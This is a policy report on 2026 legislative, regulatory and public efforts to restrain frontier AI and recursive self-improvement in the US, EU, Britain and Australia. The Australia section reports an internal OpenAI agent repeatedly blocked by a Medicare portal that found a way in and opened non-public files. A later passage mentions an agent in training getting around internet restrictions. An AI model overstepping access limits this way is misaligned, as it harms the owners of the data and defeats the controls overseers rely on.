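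The ban could already apply today, depending on which of these definitions is used. If accelerating research were enough, existing models might already count as superintelligence, because METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If the definition instead required a system to match people across a broad range of tasks, companies could argue for a long time about whether it did.

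The pause has no fixed length, which gives the president a lot of influence over it. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly by appointing officials to write lenient rules, while one who supported it could let the pause run longer.

The penalties are the harshest of the four. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The threat of dissolution should deter even a rich company, unlike a daily fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the Kill Switch Act's daily fine of $20 million and carry on until a court stopped it.

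Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, said a more measured approach was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would commit the United States to seeking such agreements, but the domestic pause would begin without them. Pausing first is a real risk if Chinese companies are only months behind, though Casar and Sanders think voluntary commitments are no substitute for a mandatory pause.

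### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November. In the Congress that sits from January 2027, the House will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, with three seats undecided in Lau and colleagues' count. The Senate will have 44 Republicans and 56 Democrats, including independents, such as Sanders, who sit with the Democrats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
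|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could pass any of the four bills through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they could abolish the 60-vote requirement by a simple majority, though many senators value it. They cannot change the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, because it is set by the Constitution. Unless Trump accepts a bill, its supporters need a quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of House Republicans to vote against him, and more if any Democrats defect.

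Trump seems unlikely to accept a ban. In late September, he told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Trump might object less to a kill switch, because it would give his administration a power it has already shown it wants.

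Some AI measures have won large cross-party majorities in the Senate. In July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In November 2026, they voted 73–25 to advance a bill partly about data centres' effect on electricity prices. Both majorities exceeded two-thirds of the Senate, but protecting states' powers or household bills burdens the industry far less than halting its research would.

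The annual defence bill may offer a better route, because vetoing it is politically riskier for a president. Trump vetoed one in December 2020 and Congress overrode him within days. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding limits on chip exports to this year's bill. An emergency power over AI could be added to the bill too, though it would still need enough Republican support to get into the text.

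### Who supports what

Republican support is strongest for audits and emergency powers. Moran co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republicans and two Democrats as the FRONTIER Act's first sponsors. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. But they signed on to the July version, and Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's changes. The act is the only one of the four proposals with both Republican support and an express power over internal research, and it could become a Democratic bill if he does not endorse the changes.

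Republicans who support AI rules can also face pressure from their own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary can't show that voters rewarded him for the bill, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

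Democrats disagree most about whether federal law should override state law. The July version of FRONTIER would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, prefers uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Lieu accepts a federal minimum but would reject a maximum. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission had already said that the June draft behind FRONTIER "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Trahan's new version moves towards Lieu's position by keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

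The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's June blueprint, which proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then stopping states from going further. The blueprint also proposed strengthening a federal centre that evaluates frontier models and having it measure recursive self-improvement.

Democrats are also divided on how far to go. Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar pause. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes his own ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, prefers independently verified safety standards and fines. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take work away from their committees.

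The bills have little time left, because the current Congress ends on January 3 and members will have to reintroduce anything unfinished. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to press for it in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

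### What states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws governing the largest AI developers. None of these laws appears to let a state stop a company from training a model.

| Law | Main approach | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| California's SB 813 | Independent verification | None apparent |
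| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and outside audits | None apparent |

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the most useful of the four for detecting self-improvement. It requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. A state official could learn that a laboratory's own research had become dangerous. But the law relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company that reported the danger accurately could continue the research.

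New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing, but not from training, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

SB 813 and SB 315 rely more on outside checks. Fortune reported that in September Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. It didn't name the law, but the description fits SB 813. Verifiers and auditors may find problems that a company would not report about itself. But a state would need another law or a court order to halt development after a bad audit. An attorney general could sue under a general law, such as public nuisance law, but would have to persuade a judge that training a model was itself harmful enough to stop.

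Legislators who want a halt may therefore lose little by accepting the July version of FRONTIER. It would limit state rules on disclosure and audits, but it would create a federal power over development that no state law provides. Opponents have other reasons to object. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and objected that it gives up state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

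States may still go further before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. California has unusual leverage because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based there, but a company could move its research to another state if California alone banned it.

### Laws and doubling times

Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold before the first audit. If a model could handle 16-hour tasks at the signing, later models would by then handle tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

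The trend behind that calculation has become hard to measure, because METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. If the doubling time were eight months instead, the increase would be nearly fivefold, and an auditor would still be examining a very different technology from the one legislators had in mind.

Congress has been slow by the same measure. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft on June 4 and split it into 11 bills to avoid sending the whole package through as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". In September, he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote in December. If task length doubled every four months, it would almost triple in the six months between the draft and a December vote. FRONTIER's main rules would be due 180 days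 after the bill became law, enough time for task length to almost triple again.

Alarm about AI did not speed up legislation much. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Lieu asked Johnson to bring the House back to Washington for emergency legislation. Johnson refused, saying "We don't need everyone to panic right now", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He argued that the United States could lose the race with China if it made rules hastily.

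An emergency power passed in advance would avoid much of this delay. Under the Kill Switch Act, rules on maintaining a shutdown capability would be due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and the secretary could issue an emergency order straight away. A company could receive an order within hours of an incident if officials knew about it and the law covered the system involved.

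## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia did

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had an emergency power to take an AI model off the European market. American legislators are still debating similar powers. Britain has no comparable power, and Australia has announced a law but not published a draft. Most frontier developers are American, so a foreign government can close its market to them more easily than it can stop a training run.

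### What the Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documents, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

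The EU's AI Act requires the AI developers it covers to address risks including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act is therefore more relevant to self-improvement than Trump's June 2 order, whose tests cover only cyber capabilities.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now go through four steps:

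1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sends a developer a request for information, with a deadline and a warning about fines for misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act allows it to demand access to the model for this purpose, including its source code.
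3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. A developer can offer commitments at this point, which the Commission can make binding.
4. The Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The EU can evaluate a model before release and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected to win a race to superintelligence might accept that fine, so losing access to the European market is the more serious threat.

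### Whether the Act reaches training

According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that cycle starts with the main training run, wherever it takes place. A Californian company that plans to sell a model in Europe should therefore be assessing the model's risks during training.

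But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue about how much the Commission can demand at that stage. The exemption matters most for a model that never goes on sale. If an American laboratory used a new model only to design the next one, the Commission would probably have no authority over either. Even after a recall, the developer could still use the model for research in its own country.

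### What the Commission had done by December

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, gives August 24. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies, some of which were Chinese. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

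The Commission toughened its language after the news about OpenAI's agents. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

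It is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel could be especially useful for detecting self-improvement, because a laboratory's own staff would probably see it first.

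By early December, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond the requests in using these powers against a developer. Four months is too short to tell whether it would use the strongest powers. Ordering a recall would be much harder than threatening one, because it would take a popular product away from millions of Europeans.

### The Omnibus delay

While the Commission was gaining these powers, the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. "High-risk" here refers to how people use a system, for example to choose job applicants or assess borrowers.

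The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready and some member states had not yet set up their regulators. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, saying that unclear rules were hurting Europe's competitiveness. Digital rights groups replied that a delay would make people wait longer for protection from discriminatory or faulty systems. They also feared that it would encourage companies to lobby for further delays.

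The case for waiting for standards is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove compliance with a test that doesn't exist. But rules on self-improvement could face the same problem, because there is no agreed test for that either, and a long wait would be much more dangerous.

The Omnibus is weak evidence that Europe would back down over frontier AI, because it did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. It may even be evidence of the opposite, since the postponed duties fall on many European businesses, while the strictest duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on foreign companies. The package also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a practice that, like human cloning, hardly anyone defended. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, less than a year after the Commission opened an investigation into such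 images from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026, lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers don't have to follow the committee's advice, and a law that dealt mainly with privacy or discrimination could satisfy much of the committee's concerns without restricting AI research.

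Some parliamentarians want to go further. By December 2025, more than 100, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed a ControlAI campaign statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, on the grounds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They made up less than a tenth of the members of the two houses at Westminster, and supporting a statement is much easier for a Labour member than voting against the government.

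Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before release, and advises ministers on what it finds. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a release or stop a training run, so it depends on developers' cooperation. If it discovered that a company was losing control of self-improving AI, it could warn the government and publish its findings, but another body would have to intervene.

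The British Parliament could act quickly if ministers wanted it to. It closed the gap in the law on human cloning in under three weeks and passed the Coronavirus Act in 2020 within a week. A British government with a majority doesn't face the Senate's 60-vote requirement or a presidential veto. Unlike most other countries outside the United States, Britain also has a major AI lab, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could forbid certain research there, but DeepMind's American owner, Google, could move the work or continue it with staff and data centres elsewhere.

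### Australia and the Medicare breach

An accident during AI development harmed Australia even though nobody was developing the model there. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal blocked the agent several times before the agent found a way in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. It opened non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

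The Australian government learned of the breach very late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
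| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email 29 days after documenting the breach, and the government took nine more days to tell its own leaders. But the longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A duty to report incidents immediately would not have helped during those weeks.

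On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon promised immediate notification in future, closer monitoring of training and a review of agent tests since November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

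Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a tougher response on November 10. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), these companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
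- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent evaluators examine their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The first duty matters because it could cover an internal test like the one that led to the Medicare breach. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

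None of this was binding by early December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendations created no new duty. The government was expected to introduce its AI bill in early 2027, according to cash.ch. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

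The breach nevertheless moved Australia from concern to a plan for compulsory rules within about two months of the first email. That supports Barnett's expectation that visible failures lead to stricter regulation, but it doesn't show much will to halt AI. "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening," Albanese said, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). His government also wants Australia to host data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a massive one outside Sydney.

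### How much influence a market gives

Banning OpenAI's products from Australia would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was never on sale there. A foreign government that wants to influence research has to make a developer care enough about that country's market to change what it does at home.

A developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if Europe insisted on inspecting the research behind every model on its market, Americans would get some protection too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". The EU has also shown that it will impose large penalties on American companies. It fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for breaking its rules on digital platforms, and in September Google stopped favouring its own services in European search results, etailment reports.

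But companies can withhold their models from the EU, as Meta did with a new one in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A company might give up even the European market rather than accept a halt on its research, because it could lose its lead over every rival. Washington might also retaliate, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. And Europe depends on American AI, as Europeans found in June when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable and Mythos.

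A developer would lose more by refusing inspections if the EU, Britain and Australia acted together. If it earned 30% of its revenue in the three markets combined, losing them would cost it ten times as much each year as the EU's maximum fine for a single violation. With the same inspections required for access to all three markets, the developer could not seek easier terms from one of them. The requirement would have to cover models the developer never intended to sell, because those could be the ones designing their successors.

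Europe may have its greatest leverage over AI in the chip industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports to China, partly because of American pressure. If it also barred ASML from supplying and servicing factories that make chips for American AI laboratories, the supply of new computing power would eventually shrink.

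It would be slow, though, because existing chips would keep working, and laboratories could use them to look for more efficient algorithms. It would also hurt European industry and provoke the United States. The Netherlands would be much more likely to use this power to enforce an agreement that the United States had joined, such as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, than to force the United States into one.

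## What employees, campaigners, companies and voters did

In 2026, people who build AI called for slower development, campaigners demanded a freeze, and voters restricted data centres in about 40 local ballots. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some but not all of their work. Politicians felt the pressure, but much of it came from people worried about bills, water and noise, and little of it was aimed at self-improvement.

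### Warnings from inside the industry

In its June essay, Anthropic wanted the option of a pause so that safety research and public institutions could catch up, but it did not announce a pause of its own. IGP notes that Anthropic promised to study what a credible pause would require. The company also promised to talk with policymakers, civil society and rival companies and to publish the results.

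The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, with more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Days later, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report that research is getting out of control, but only the other two proposals would slow it down, and no company can carry those out alone.

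The companies paused some work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

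These pauses are good evidence that a company will temporarily stop valuable work when its own systems misbehave. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. A short pause also gives little extra time. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks.

### Whether such calls lead to laws

A warning from a developer makes it easier for a politician to act without looking foolish. Lieu, for instance, asked for emergency legislation after Amodei called for a slower pace.

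But voluntary action also gives a government an excuse not to legislate. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, AI companies signed the White House accord. It included outside auditors much like the evaluators he had proposed, but no agreement to slow down. AP reports that the accord did not rule out future regulation, so it may be a first step. By December, though, the industry's calls had led to voluntary commitments but no binding limit on research.

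Critics also accuse the companies of self-interest. A developer that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is, which is useful before a share sale. A pause could preserve the leaders' advantage, and expensive safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. IGP worries instead that Anthropic's account of the risks encourages American officials to see AI as a weapon in their competition with China. It also points out that humanity has survived the three years since the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a poor argument, because the letter's most serious warnings were about systems that nobody had built yet.

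The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that some of these warnings hurt the people or companies that gave them. NDTV reported that Coxon resigned before his equity in Anthropic vested, which is hard to explain as marketing. In a filing with the US securities regulator on November 10, Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that campaigners suing the company quoted the filing against it two days later. But companies also disclose risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the filing is weaker evidence of sincerity than the resignation.

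A company can be self-interested and still be right about the danger, so a better test of its sincerity is whether it supports a law that could stop its own training runs. Anthropic has asked for a legal process to block unsafe deployments, and OpenAI has asked for a duty to track progress towards self-improvement, but neither measure would stop a training run.

### Campaigns for a halt

Several campaigns want governments to go much further.

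| Campaign | Main demand | Size or money | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 signatures | No ban |
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI and a ban on superintelligence | Support from over 100 British parliamentarians | No British bill |
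| PauseAI | An international treaty to pause training of the most powerful models | Volunteer groups in several countries | 60 British parliamentarians signed its 2025 letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise |
| Irreplaceable | Halt all frontier AI development | A seven-figure campaign | Too early to tell |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 statement. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon later appeared alongside Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly. Such a broad alliance could help win the Republican votes a halt would need, though Bannon holds no office.

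Irreplaceable draws more heavily on the left. It wants ordinary Americans to have "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy it creates and "a slowdown" of systems that threaten humanity. The page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which called on people to walk out on October 20, lists 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. These groups have members and organising experience, which earlier AI safety campaigns mostly lacked. They have less influence with the Republicans whose votes a law might need.

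At the start of December, Irreplaceable launched its campaign, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws. He also expects the position of those who want no limits on AI to collapse suddenly.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* begins in 2026 with public anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and harm to children. The group would then build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and push a new president and Congress to act in 2029. Binding rules would be in place by January 1, 2030, almost two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. This schedule may be realistic for changing American law, but it would be too late if uncontrolled self-improvement began in 2028.

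Commentators also disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement is a good model for AI campaigners. In the left-wing magazine The Nation, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) argued for learning from the freeze. In the conservative National Review, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) revived the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Opponents of the original freeze argued that it would lock in Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with less reason to negotiate.

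Rothman's objection is stronger against an American freeze on AI than it was against the nuclear freeze. Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop, while Irreplaceable's published plan mentions only federal legislation. A campaign could answer Rothman by asking Congress to make the freeze conditional on a verified agreement with China, but the freeze would then have to wait for that agreement.

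On November 12, the campaign group Public Citizen and three other plaintiffs sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's AI business in San Francisco. Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The injunction would go further than the AI Kill Switch Act, because it would cover research on models that nobody outside the company uses.

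The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They say the companies are violating the state's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Their case uses the companies' own warnings, so those warnings have at least helped opponents make a legal argument.

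The lawsuit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under the unfair-practices law must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. A judge would also have to decide what makes one AI system "more capable" than another, and might prefer to leave such a large economic decision to legislators.

### Money on the other side

The campaigns' budgets are small compared with the industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, more than twelve times the cost of any seven-figure campaign. (A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying that year, though not all of it concerned AI.

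Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Musk alone spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, a record for an individual donor. Much of that supported Republicans and conservative groups in general, so not all of it should be counted as spending against AI rules. The article also quotes a claim by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in presenting itself as the underdog.

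The AI industry's political spending was also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In Ohio, AI companies put millions into candidates from both parties, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn this money into wins. That is encouraging for anyone who feared the industry could buy an election. But lobbying may be much more effective on the details of a bill, because very few voters will notice how a committee defines "recursive self-improvement", even though they notice a data centre proposed near their homes.

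### What the exit poll measured

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. The widely reported 56% is the sum of these two figures.

News reports differ on what the issue was. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes it as AI and data centres, whereas Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes it as AI data centres. Someone worried about a new building's demand for electricity could truthfully answer a question about either issue without having any view on AI research.

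Voters could also describe any number of issues as crucial. When an NBC poll in October asked people to name the most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres, Reason reports. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. These results are compatible with the 56%, since an issue can influence a vote without being the voter's main concern.

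It's hard to tell whether data centres changed the results of the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted mainly for Republicans. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults, which found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but other grievances against Trump or the technology industry could explain some of the connection.

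However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres by then, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used these advertisements mainly in difficult races.

Politicians may draw a lesson from what happened to individual officeholders, although no politician has yet lost office for letting an AI company automate its research. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new data centre permits but still lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.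 In the Ohio city of Piqua, voters recalled three commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

### Counting the ballot measures

Two counts of the local ballot measures circulated after the election. In one, 33 of 45 restrictions had passed, and in the other, more than 40 had. Both cover mostly the same votes, but at different times. Engadget took the lower figure from a tracking website early the morning after the election, when 33 measures had passed, one had failed, the site expected six more to pass, and five places had published no results.

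The complete counts are far more one-sided. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published on November 16, reports 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 restrictions approved and one defeated. The counts may differ partly because some places voted on several questions, such as Wilmington, Ohio, which had four separate zoning changes on its ballot.

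Voters had already favoured limits in six measures before November 3, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Adding those to the 41 on election day gives 47 measures for the year, of which 46 went against data centres. These totals match those from the election website Ballotpedia, cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). So the best summary for election day is 40 out of 41, and the "33 of 45" figure is an unfinished count.

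The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

The 40 out of 41 result doesn't measure national opinion. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, Capital B reports, so they were most likely to reach the ballot where opponents were already organised. Ohio alone had 21 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). National surveys do find that most people don't want a data centre nearby, but the margins in these towns are weak evidence of how a national vote would go.

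Many of the measures were also milder than outright bans. Some apply only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, while others last 180 days or require public approval. Projects that already had permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

### Why these votes say little about self-improvement

The Conversation's researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. In their answers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, including people who simply wanted better regulation. Angela Huffman, one of the organisers in Ohio, objects to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents get, but says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

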